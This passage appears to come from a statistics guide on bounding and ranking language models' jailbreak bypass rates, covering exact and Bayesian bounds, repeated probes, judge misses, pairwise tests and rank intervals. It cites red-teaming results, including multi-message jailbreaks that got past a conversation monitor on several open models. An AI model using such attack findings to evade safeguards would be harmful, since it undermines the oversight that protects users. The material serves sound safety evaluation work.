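Testers have to choose the row and column before they start. Suppose they plan on 299 clean probes, see one bypass, and then extend the test to 473, hoping to use the last column. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% can now pass at either 299 or 473 probes, and it does so 7.6% of the time, which is more than the 5% error the testers will state. Testers who want the option to extend can use the betting bound described earlier, which is almost as tight when every probe is clean.

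### Seven bounds for the same clean record

Statisticians have proposed many other intervals for a proportion, and these intervals differ most when the count is zero. The table applies several of them to models A and B. Its last column gives the probability of seeing no bypass in 60 probes if the true rate equals each method's limit for A. For a sound one-sided 95% bound, that probability should be at most 5%.

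| Method | Limit for 0 of 60 | Limit for 0 of 600 | Chance of 60 clean probes at that limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Exact, one-sided | 4.9% | 0.50% | 5.0% |
| Exact, two-sided | 6.0% | 0.61% | 2.5% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 6.0% | 0.64% | 2.4% |
| Agresti–Coull, two-sided | 7.2% | 0.77% | 1.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior, one-sided | 4.8% | 0.50% | 5.3% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior, one-sided | 3.1% | 0.32% | 14.8% |

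The normal approximation is useless here because it gives an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* shows this happening on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. The approximation is unreliable even when there are a few bypasses. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, the 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The extra trial matters because an interval based on a single success just reaches 0.5% with 591 trials and just misses it with 592. Coverage is also low for a survey of 600 probes with a true rate near 0.5%, like the one for model C.

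The exact method uses the binomial distribution directly, and its guarantee holds whatever the true rate is. Its two-sided version is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" because it usually contains the true rate more often than the stated 95%, which makes it wider than necessary. For up to 40 trials, they prefer the Wilson interval or one based on the Jeffreys prior. For larger samples, they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, mainly because it is the easiest to explain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also recommends the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, instead of the exact interval.

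These recommendations depend on what "95%" should mean. Some accept an interval that contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average over the possible true rates, even if it does worse at some of them. Others treat 95% as a minimum at every possible true rate. Casella took the second view in the discussion printed with Brown and colleagues' paper ("when you say 95% you should mean 95%!"). In the same discussion, Corcoran and Mehta argued that containing the true rate too often is better than containing it too rarely, and found that improved exact intervals were only slightly longer than the approximate ones.

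For a jailbreak survey the second view is more convincing. A bound that is too low may lead someone to release or buy an unsafe model, while one that is slightly too high costs some extra testing. The averages also cover the wrong range. The simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* draw true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so a method could do badly between 0% and 5% and hardly lose any marks. (The paper does try other distributions, including one for models that are expected to score badly, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation.)

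With a zero count, the two sides differ less than their arguments suggest. Brown and colleagues found the Jeffreys upper limit at zero "too small" and replaced it with the exact two-sided limit. For 30 clean trials, this raises the limit from 8.0% to 11.6%. The Wilson limit at zero is also very close to the exact two-sided one, so a survey that already reports Wilson intervals doesn't need to change them.

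### One side or two?

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When the count is zero, the lower limit is zero and can't be too high, so only the upper error remains. The "95%" interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's statistics software guide *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out. For model A, the upper limit is 4.9% at 95% confidence and 6.0% at 97.5%.

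The one-sided bound suits a safety claim, which only needs an upper limit on the bypass rate. A two-sided interval makes sense in a table where most models have bypasses and readers will want both ends. Either is fine if the testers label it and use it for every model. If they use two-sided intervals for models with bypasses and one-sided bounds for models with none, the true rate can fall above the upper limit up to 5% of the time and below the lower limit up to 2.5% of the time, so the total error can exceed the stated 5%.

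A one-sided Wilson bound is best avoided here. For A it is 4.3%, but a model with that true rate would have a 7.1% chance of passing 60 probes without a bypass, more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow. The exact bound doesn't have this problem and is as easy to compute.

### The dispute over priors

Testers need a prior to state the probability that a model's bypass rate is below some figure. A prior is a distribution that describes what they believed about the rate before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which acts like an imaginary earlier test with $a$ bypasses and $b$ clean probes. After $n$ clean probes, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters $a$ and $b+n$.

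The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both meant to express ignorance about the rate. The uniform prior has $a = b = 1$ and makes all rates from 0% to 100% equally likely. After a clean test, its 95% limit is $1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, which is the exact bound for a clean test with one more probe. The Jeffreys prior has $a = b = \tfrac12$ and puts more weight close to 0% and 100%. Its limit for A is 3.1%, about a third lower than the uniform prior's 4.8%.

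Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the choice of prior can change the limit. Their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. By setting $a = b$ to a value between 0 and 1, an analyst can get any 95% limit from almost zero to 1.8%. They conclude that no such analysis can claim to be objective. Any prior with $a = b$ also gives even odds that the rate is above 50%, which is implausible for a contrast agent.

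The recommended approach is to include existing knowledge in the prior. In the medical example, an older contrast agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The prior for the new agent has that average and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, which gives a beta distribution with $a = 0.042$ and $b = 27.96$. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% by the rule of three.

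The case for doing this is reasonable, since the rule of three leaves open a risk twelve times that of the old agent, which a doctor who knows the drugs are similar may find silly. But the low limit comes mostly from the prior. A beta distribution with such a small $a$ has about two thirds of its probability below one in a million. The analyst therefore started out believing that the drug was probably almost harmless, which the two stated facts, an average and a 95% limit, don't suggest. The lower end of a prior fitted this way is worth checking too.

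Testers could base the prior on an earlier model in the same family. In an invented example, the previous version had a bypass rate of about 0.5%, which the testers express as $a = 1$ and $b = 199$. After 60 clean probes on the new version, the 95% limit is 1.1%, while the exact bound is 4.9%. If the new version is worse, with a true rate of 3%, it has a 16% chance of passing all 60 probes, and the testers would then publish a limit well below the true rate.

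New versions are sometimes worse at resisting jailbreaks. In Franco's survey, persuasive rewording worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, so a prior based on the older model would have been badly wrong about the newer one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* similarly warns that reliable prior information is usually unavailable and that an arbitrary choice of prior introduces bias. In a public ranking, priors based on earlier models would also let developers with a good record get low bounds from little testing, an advantage new developers wouldn't have.

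Testers can still report a Bayesian bound beside the exact one, with the prior and its source, for readers who accept that prior. The exact bound should come first because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the developer.

### When a high estimate is not the cautious one

Winkler and colleagues also object to treating an upper bound as a safe number to put into further calculations. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false positive rate could be as high as 0.023%. Using that upper bound put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%, lower than the 5.3% they got with their own best estimate of the false positive rate, one in 14,000.

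The same thing can happen when testers correct a survey for the judge's false positives. Suppose the judge made no mistakes on 299 labelled refusals, which puts the upper bound on its false positive rate at 1%. Subtracting the full 1% from an observed bypass rate of 1.2% would leave only about 0.2%, which favours the model. The cautious choice is to subtract nothing or to have people read the flagged replies.

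*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule of three becomes increasingly pessimistic as people combine risks, and proposes a single estimate for each risk instead. Suppose 600 clean probes cover ten harm categories, with 60 probes each. The bound for each category is 4.9%, and averaging the ten bounds also gives 4.9%. But the bound for the average rate over the ten categories is 0.50%, because all 600 probes count towards it. Both figures are correct, and testers should compute each category's bound from its 60 probes and the bound for the average rate from all 600.

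A best guess is more useful than a bound for forecasting the number of harmful replies. Under the uniform prior, the posterior mean is $1/(n+2)$, which is 1.6% for A and 0.17% for B. The Jeffreys prior gives about half as much, so a forecast should include the prior used.

### Clean repeats of the same requests

The calculations so far treat every probe as independent. Suppose the testers send 50 requests 20 times each and see no bypass. Treating the 1,000 probes as independent gives a bound of 0.30%. But if each request either always or never gets through, repeats add no information, so the testers have only 50 independent results and the bound is 5.8%.

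The correct bound usually lies between these extremes. If $\rho$, the between-request share of the variance, is 0.3, the design effect makes the 1,000 probes equivalent to about 149 independent ones, and the bound is 2.0%.

| Assumption about repeats | Equivalent independent probes | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fully independent ($\rho$ = 0) | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Partly related ($\rho$ = 0.3) | 149 | 2.0% |
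| Repeats add nothing ($\rho$ = 1) | 50 | 5.8% |

This correction is approximate because two models can have the same $\rho$ but different chances of showing no bypass. In the least favourable case with $\rho$ = 0.3, about 6% of requests get through 31% of the time and the rest never do. The true rate could then be up to 1.8%. If success chances instead follow a beta distribution, the upper bound is about 1.0%. The corrected bound of 2.0% is therefore slightly cautious in this example.

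Testers can't tell from a survey with no bypasses which row of the table applies, so they have to get $\rho$ from another source. They estimate $\rho$ by comparing how much verdicts vary between requests with how much they vary within each one, but both are zero when every verdict is the same. Resampling the requests by computer doesn't help either, since every resample contains only zeros.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well borrowing works on ordinary benchmarks, where groups of problems share a source. One experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu drew sets of 40 tasks from fewer and fewer repositories and measured how much more the score varied between draws. An estimate based on ten earlier submissions predicted this increase to within 3% for a typical submission among 119 others, provided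 the tasks came from at least two repositories. An estimate based on three earlier submissions was nearly as accurate.

Borrowing $\rho$ also worked better than using the concentrated sample alone. The 95% intervals made by resampling repositories contained the true score only 53% of the time when all the tasks in each draw came from two repositories, and never when they came from one. When Qiu widened ordinary intervals using the borrowed $\rho$, they contained the true score 94% or 95% of the time.

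A borrowed value of $\rho$ that suits a typical system can be wrong for a particular one, because $\rho$ differed about tenfold between submissions, from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90%. The method also failed for best-of-16 scores on a set of mathematics problems, where widened 95% intervals contained the true score only 76% to 85% of the time. The programming systems all solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks, so we can't tell from these results how well $\rho$ applies to a model that almost never fails.

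The most relevant source for a jailbreak survey is probably another target that was bypassed by the same attacks on the same requests. The same model with its filters off, or an earlier version of it, could also serve. The fits by Feng and colleagues, mentioned earlier, imply values from about 0.06 to 0.63 for different attacks and targets. In the 50-request survey, that range moves the bound from about 0.6% to nearly 4%. If the available sources disagree, testers should use the highest plausible value and say where it came from.

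They can also avoid $\rho$ by counting requests rather than tries. None of the 50 requests got through in 20 tries, so 5.8% is an exact upper bound on the best-of-20 rate, assuming only that the requests are independent. The single-try rate can't be higher than the best-of-20 rate, so the bound holds for both. Sending 1,000 different requests once each would have given a tighter bound on the single-try rate, 0.30% if none had got through, without any assumption about repeats.

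### Bypasses that the judge missed

A clean record may also mean that the judge missed something. If the judge's sensitivity is $q$, the chance of a flag on any probe is at least $qp$, where $p$ is the true bypass rate. With no flags, the exact bound applies to $qp$, so

$$p \le \frac{u}{q}.$$

For model B and a judge that catches 90% of bypasses, this correction raises the bound from 0.50% to 0.55%. The correction is small when the judge catches most bypasses and grows as it misses more. A small judge model in Bin Safi's study detected none of 128 compliant replies. It would have reported no bypasses for any target, however many probes were run.

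The judge's sensitivity is also an estimate, and its uncertainty raises the bound. *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) reports no successes in 500 conversations that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for offensive content. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.94 and missed two bypasses, so the labelled sample must have contained only about 34 real ones. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound for 500 probes with no flagged bypass is 0.60%, and dividing by 0.94 gives 0.64%. But two misses out of 34 are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 0.83. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, testers can compute both limits at 97.5%. The upper bound on the rate of flagged bypasses is then 0.74% and the lower bound on sensitivity is 0.80. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper bound of about 0.9% on the true bypass rate.

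Even that assumes the judge works as well on Gemini's replies as on the other models'. Gemini produced only about 15 successes in the whole study, so the labelled sample can't have included many of them. Any well-defended target has this problem, because it produces almost no bypasses to test the judge on. One remedy is to mix known harmful replies, perhaps from the same model without its safeguards, into the survey's replies and count how many of them the judge catches.

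Reading the replies is simpler when the survey is small. If people read all 600 of B's replies and find no bypass, the judge's errors no longer matter, although the readers' own errors might. If they read only a sample, they need a bound on the bypasses in the rest. Suppose that, in the audit example from the previous section, people had found no missed bypass among the 500 unflagged replies they read. The exact upper bound on the bypass rate among all 9,882 unflagged replies would still be 0.60%, or nearly 60 replies. Adding the 18 confirmed bypasses gives an upper bound of about 0.8% on the overall rate, more than four times the estimate of 0.18%.

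### What a low bound leaves open

A low bound on the single-try rate can be falsely reassuring, because an attacker can try many times. If B's true rate were at its bound of 0.50%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent tries would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 10%, testers would need about 28,400 clean probes, or roughly 28 for each try the attacker makes.

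The bound also applies only to the average over the attacks in the survey. If B's 600 probes were split evenly among 20 attacks, each attack got 30 probes, and the bound for any single attack is 9.5%. Seeing no bypasses is therefore compatible with 19 attacks that never work and one that works nearly one time in ten, and an attacker who discovers that one has no reason to use the others. Bounding the rate of the most effective attack requires a large enough sample of each attack.

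The bound does not cover attacks outside the set, however many probes the testers send. For example, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, sent 100 single-message jailbreak prompts to each of six open models with no added defences. Four of the models refused every prompt, which gives each of them an exact one-sided bound of 3.0%. The researchers then used attacks that spread a request over four messages, with a monitor running on the conversation.

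| Model | Single message, no defence | Four messages, with a monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 75.7% |

The bound of 3.0% was the same for all four models, so it didn't show these differences. It was valid for single-message prompts of the kind tested. As a bound on jailbreaks in general, it would have been too low for every model in the table, and by a factor of 25 for DeepSeek-R1.

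A result of zero bypasses may also not hold when the settings change. When Pratap and colleagues put a defence called Erase-and-Check in front of DeepSeek-R1 and ran the single-message prompts again, the success rate was 11%. They attribute the increase to the defence. A true rate below 3% would be very unlikely to produce 11 successes in 100 conversations, so whatever the cause, the bound for the bare model doesn't apply to the model with that defence.

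### Wording the result

*Automating Deception* gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.0% to 0.8% for the 500 conversations in its appendix, which is a sound way to report them. Its abstract makes a looser claim, that Gemini 2.5 Flash is "nearly immune" to these attacks. All 500 conversations followed one five-message template, so they are little evidence about conversations that take another form.

A better result line gives the count first and then everything a reader needs to recompute the bound or to see where it stops applying. For model B, assuming 600 different requests and a judge with 90% sensitivity, it could read:

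> **Model B (version, settings and test dates)** produced no bypasses in 600 probes. Each probe was a different request, sent once, with 30 requests for each of 20 listed attacks. The judge, [name and version], detected 90% of the bypasses in a labelled set of this model's replies. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the bypass rate is 0.50%, or 0.55% after allowing for bypasses the judge may have missed. The bound covers single attempts with this mix of attacks and requests, but not other attacks, repeated attempts or later versions of the model.

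The survey with repeats needs a line about $\rho$, and it should give the bound that doesn't depend on it:

> **Model D (version, settings and test dates)** was bypassed in 0 of 1,000 probes. We sent each of 50 requests 20 times, using one listed attack, and people read every reply. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the bypass rate is 2.0%, assuming $\rho$ = 0.3 as measured on [other target] with the same requests and attack. Without an assumption about repeats, the upper bound is 5.8%, which also applies to the share of requests broken within 20 tries. Neither bound covers other attacks.

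If a table has room for only one rate per model, "below 0.55%" is a better entry for B than "0%", with the number of probes in the next column and "one-sided 95%" in the heading. Each such entry has a 5% risk of error, so a table with many models that had no observed bypasses needs stricter bounds if they are all to hold at once. A failed search for a universal jailbreak needs different wording, because the search has no fixed number of comparable probes. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for instance, bounds the attacker's cost instead of a rate.

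## Testing differences and ranking models

Ranking models means comparing every pair of them, whereas an upper bound describes only one model. Models A, B and C had 0 bypasses in 60 probes, 0 in 600 and 3 in 600, which gave upper bounds of 4.9%, 0.50% and 1.3%. These bypass counts are too small to rank the three models.

### Models A, B and C, pair by pair

If A and C were equally weak, their three bypasses would be spread at random over their 660 probes. The chance that all three would land on C is

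$$\frac{600}{660}\times\frac{599}{659}\times\frac{598}{658} = 0.75.$$

So C would have all three bypasses 75% of the time just because it got ten times as many probes.

Fisher's exact test applies this reasoning. It holds the total number of bypasses fixed and calculates the probability of a split at least as unlikely as the observed one if both models had the same true bypass rate. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a difference is significant if the p-value is below 5%. A two-sided test counts unlikely splits in either direction, which is right unless the testers had reason to expect a particular order beforehand.

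For A and C the p-value is 1, because the observed split is the most likely one. For B and C it is 0.25. Their budgets are equal, so if they were equally resistant, each of the three bypasses would be about as likely to fall on one as on the other, and all three would fall on the same model about a quarter of the time. A and B had no bypasses, so there is nothing to test.

An interval for the difference is more informative, because it shows how large the gap could be. The usual formula adds the squared standard errors of the two rates, and it fails here because a clean model's standard error comes out as zero. A method that Newcombe published in 1998 uses each model's Wilson limits instead. If the observed rates are $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$, with limits $l_1, u_1$ and $l_2, u_2$, the interval for $p_1-p_2$ runs from

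$$\hat p_1-\hat p_2-\sqrt{(\hat p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-\hat p_2)^2} \quad\text{to}\quad \hat p_1-\hat p_2+\sqrt{(u_1-\hat p_1)^2+(\hat p_2-l_2)^2}.$$

| Difference | Observed | 95% interval | Fisher p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C minus B | 0.5 points | −0.2 to 1.5 | 0.25 |
| C minus A | 0.5 points | −5.5 to 1.5 | 1 |
| B minus A | 0 points | −6.0 to 0.6 | 1 |

C's true rate could be anywhere from 5.5 points lower than A's to 1.5 points higher. The interval for the difference between C and B is much narrower, but it also includes zero.

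### How large a gap has to be

When two models have equal probe budgets and bypasses are rare, Fisher's test is almost the same as tossing a fair coin to assign each bypass to one of the models. A result of 0 against 5 bypasses has a two-sided p-value of $2\times(1/2)^5$, or about 0.06, so the difference first becomes significant at the 5% level at 0 against 6, where the p-value is about 0.03. The gap needed for significance grows with the lower count.

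| Bypasses on the better model | Fewest on the other model for significance |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |

The testers could therefore say that another model was weaker than C only if it had at least 12 bypasses in 600 tests, a rate of 2.0%.

Testers can work out in advance how many probes they need. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For independent probes, the formula in Miller reduces to

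$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where 1.96 sets the two-sided 5% level and 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

| True rates | Probes needed per model |
|---|---:|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.5% and 1.0% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.5% and 0.6% | 86,000 |

Fisher's test is slightly stricter than the test behind the formula, so it needs about 5,100 probes per model to distinguish bypass rates of 0.5% and 1.0%. With 600 probes per model, it would detect that twofold difference only about 9% of the time.

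Attack benchmarks are usually much smaller. In *GuidedBench*, Huang and colleagues checked whether their 200 cases were enough by drawing random samples of 10 to 200 cases, 1,000 times for each size. At 200 cases, the 95% interval for an attack's success rate was 6.21 percentage points wide on average. They correctly argue that this is enough for comparing attack methods, because the methods' success rates typically differ by more than 10 points.

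Testing each model with 200 probes isn't enough to rank well-defended models. At that sample size, models with true bypass rates of 0.5% and 1.0% would average one and two bypasses. Even compared with a model that had no bypasses, a model would need six, or 3%, to be significantly worse. The average confidence interval width also doesn't indicate the uncertainty for rates near zero, where resampling becomes unreliable.

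### Using the same requests for every model

When two models get the same attacked requests, testers can compare them request by request. Requests that got through on both models, or on neither, don't help show which is weaker, so McNemar's test uses only those that got through on one model but not the other. It assumes that if the models are equally weak, each of these requests was equally likely to get through on either one.

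Suppose two models receive the same 1,000 requests, and 12 bypass the first model while 24 bypass the second. Fisher's test, which treats the two sets of results as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.06. If ten of those requests got through on both models, then 2 got through only on the first and 14 only on the second. McNemar's test, which compares those two counts, gives 0.004.

Pairing often helps less than this at low rates. If one model has no bypasses, there is no overlap to remove, and the p-value is practically the same as Fisher's. More generally, for two models with similar rates, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a share $\rho r$. Here $\rho$ is the between-request share of the variance, as before, and $r$ is the correlation between the two models' chances on each request. With $\rho$ = 0.3 and $r$ = 0.5 the saving is 15%, which brings 4,700 probes down to about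 4,000. (Miller's own example has $\rho$ = 1 and $r$ = 0.5. The paper puts the saving at a third, but its formula gives a half, so the 969 questions that it recommends for detecting a 3-point gap should be about 730.)

As with a single rate, testers who repeat requests should average the verdicts for each request before comparing models. Twelve bypasses for one model and none for the other give a p-value of 0.0005 if every probe is independent. If all 12 came from repeats of three requests, there are only three independent comparisons and the p-value is 0.25.

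Ignoring such links produces far too many significant results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a test at the nominal 5% level would find a difference between two equal models 24% to 43% of the time.

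Results on different requests can also be correlated because the requests are similar. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped similar prompts from four sets of attacks and found that treating prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one set, the gap between two small models shrank from 10 points to 2 when each group counted equally. Their corrected intervals are often narrower than the uncorrected ones, although a smaller effective sample should make them wider. This is probably because their method assumes one success rate within each group and doesn't account for the chance that other groups of prompts would have given a different average.

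### Overlapping intervals and claims of equality

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way to evaluate models, counts two models as different only when their intervals do not overlap. This rule rarely produces a false alarm, but it misses real differences.

Two models' 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when their bypass rates differ significantly. With 20 bypasses in 2,000 probes, the Wilson interval is 0.65% to 1.54%, and with 38 in 2,000 it is 1.39% to 2.60%. These intervals overlap, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.025. If each rate has a standard error of $s$, the intervals overlap until the gap between the rates reaches $3.92s$. The standard error of the difference is only $1.41s$, so a gap of $2.77s$ is significant at the 5% level. Requiring the intervals not to overlap therefore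 gives a false alarm for two equal models about 0.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A non-significant test also does not show that two models are equal. B and C did not differ significantly, but C could still be 1.5 points worse. To claim equality, testers have to choose a margin that they consider negligible and show that the whole interval for the difference lies inside it. They usually use a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance of error on each side. If two models both have a true rate of 0.5%, showing that they are within half a point of each other takes about 3,400 probes per model for 80% power. *A Calibrated Instrument* fixes such margins in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be an error. A jailbreak survey could run the same check by entering one model twice under different names.

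### Many models at once

Twenty models make 190 pairs. If all twenty were equally resistant and each test had a 5% error rate, about nine pairs would look different by chance. (Fisher's test would produce fewer, because its real error rate is below 5% when counts are small.)

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs without a correction gave at least one false difference 19% of the time. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests, cut this to 4%.

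Holm's correction keeps the same guarantee and finds more real differences. With $m$ tests, it compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 general-knowledge questions, where accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without a correction, and three still did under either Bonferroni or Holm. One of those three fell just short under a different but equally defensible statistical model, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033.

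Jailbreak studies don't always correct for multiple comparisons. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models with 250 results each, and reports that 14 of 21 pairs differ significantly at the 5% level before any correction. Chance alone would produce about one such pair, so most of the differences are probably real, but readers can't tell which. The study describes itself as exploratory. Two of its pairs have p-values below 0.001, which would pass any of these corrections.

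When bypasses are rare, correcting for multiple comparisons makes it much harder to show that one model is worse than another. With 190 pairs of models, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance cutoff to 0.00026, and a model would need 13 bypasses against another's zero to be judged significantly worse, up from six without the correction. If the testers decide beforehand to compare 19 models with one reference model, they run only 19 tests, and ten bypasses against zero are enough.

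Upper bounds also need to be corrected for the number of models. If 20 models all show no bypasses and each gets a separate 95% bound, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 64%. To have 95% confidence that all 20 bounds are correct, the testers allow each a 0.25% chance of error. Since $-\ln 0.0025$ is about 6, the bound for $n$ probes becomes roughly $6/n$ instead of $3/n$. For 600 probes with no bypasses, the exact bound rises from 0.50% to 0.99%.

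### Intervals for ranks

Once the testers have corrected the pairwise tests, they can turn them into an interval for each model's rank. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls a pair "statistically resolved" when the interval for the difference excludes zero. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, count the resolved pairs. If rank 1 is the lowest bypass rate among $K$ models, then

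$$\text{best rank} = 1+\#\{\text{models significantly better}\},$$
$$\text{worst rank} = K-\#\{\text{models significantly worse}\}.$$

The tests found no significant difference between any two of models A, B and C, so each model's rank interval runs from 1 to 3. The next table shows results for five invented models with 1,000 independent probes each, after Holm's correction for the ten pairwise tests.

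| Model | Bypasses | Significantly better than | Rank interval |
|---|---:|---|---|
| P | 0 | R, S, T | 1–2 |
| Q | 3 | S, T | 1–3 |
| R | 12 | T | 2–4 |
| S | 15 | T | 3–4 |
| T | 60 | none | 5 |

P and Q are tied, and so are Q and R, but P is significantly better than R. Tied groups can therefore overlap, so dividing the list into separate tiers would hide some of these results. Printing the rank interval beside each model avoids the need for tiers.

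With at least 95% confidence, all of these intervals are correct at once. A reader interested in a single model chosen in advance needs only the tests that involve it, and gets an interval that is no wider and often narrower. *csranks* (2024), which presents software for both kinds of interval, uses mathematics scores from the PISA school tests as its example. The interval for the United Kingdom alone runs from 7th to 23rd place. The joint interval for Germany runs from 7th to 24th, while those for Mexico and Chile, near the bottom, cover only two places each. Ranks are most uncertain where scores are close together. In a jailbreak survey, that may well be at the top of the table, where several models have bypass rates near zero.

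Resampling is a popular way to get rank intervals, but it fails when a model has no recorded bypasses. Resamples of A's and B's probes always have zero bypasses because the original records have none. C has three bypasses, and only about 5% of its resamples leave out all three. Resampling would therefore rank C last with 95% confidence, although Fisher's test gives no evidence of this. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, 2024) ranks political parties from survey counts and finds that intervals designed for small samples often do better than resampling.

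The result also depends on what the testers treat as a unit. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on a benchmark with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each prompt. The models were clearly distinguishable when all 570,000 answers per model were treated as separate units. But when the subjects were treated as a sample from a wider range, many intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. In a jailbreak survey, the equivalent units might be harm categories or attacks, and there are often only ten or twenty of those.

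With enough probes, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a stated margin, such as 2 percentage points of accuracy. For low bypass rates, the margin would have to be far smaller, perhaps a tenth of a point, or be stated as a ratio, such as one model's rate being twice the other's.

### Sorting by observed rate or by upper bound

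A published table has to list the models in some order, and readers will treat that order as a ranking whatever the intervals show.

| Model | Place by observed rate | Place by upper bound | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | joint first | third | 1–3 |
| B | joint first | first | 1–3 |
| C | third | second | 1–3 |

Sorting by observed rate favours models with few probes, as A's place shows, and sorting by upper bound has the opposite bias. A model with 50 bypasses in 10,000 probes has an upper bound of 0.63%, so it would rank ahead of a model with no bypasses in 400 probes, whose bound is 0.75%. When models are sorted by upper bound, a developer can usually expect to improve a model's rank by paying for more testing, without making the model any safer, and a new or expensive model starts near the bottom.

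Ranking by observed rate and ranking by upper bound give the same order when budgets are equal, which is one more reason to equalise budgets. When budgets differ, the upper bound is the better choice for a table that people will use to pick a safe model. It mostly errs by ranking a good model too low, whereas the observed rate can put a barely tested model first. Testers can limit the unfairness by requiring a minimum number of probes and listing models that fall short, as Model A would, separately as "not tested enough to rank".

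### From models to families

A comparison of developers' safety can depend on which model represents each developer. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco reports jailbreak success rates on a comparable basis for three Anthropic models, and they range from 2.72% to 8.19%, a threefold difference.

The pooled rate over the 46,956 attempts behind those figures is 5.56%. If the attempts are independent, the margin of error for these three versions is about 0.2 points. For Anthropic's models in general, the sample size is three, and the usual interval for an average of three numbers is 5.56% plus or minus 6.8 points, which runs from below zero to above 12%. More attempts on the same versions would hardly narrow that interval.

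Even that calculation assumes the versions are independent draws, but versions of one model often share training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They trained three models from scratch on each of 25 data mixtures, then made two safety-trained versions of each model that differed only in the order of the safety training examples. They sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, to all 150 resulting models.

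Two models built on the same base model were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their success rates. For models trained separately, the correlation was 0.811 when they used the same training data and 0.779 when they used different data. Two versions that share a base model therefore provide little more than one sample of which jailbreaks work, but outsiders often don't know whether two commercial versions share a base model.

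How *often* jailbreaks succeeded depended more on the data. The data mixture accounted for 49% of the variance in overall rates, the training run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, all with wide margins of error. Comparing two mixtures using one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per mixture. These were small models with 1 billion parameters, and jailbreaks worked on them more than a quarter of the time, so the percentages may not apply to well-defended commercial models. They matter to anyone who credits a developer's training method for one flagship model's results, but not to a buyer, who will use the particular model that the survey tested.

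### Separating family, version and request

A multilevel model, also called a mixed model, estimates these sources of variation together. For version $v$ from family $f$ and request $i$, a simple one is

$$\ln\frac{p_{vi}}{1-p_{vi}} = \mu + a_f + b_v + c_i.$$

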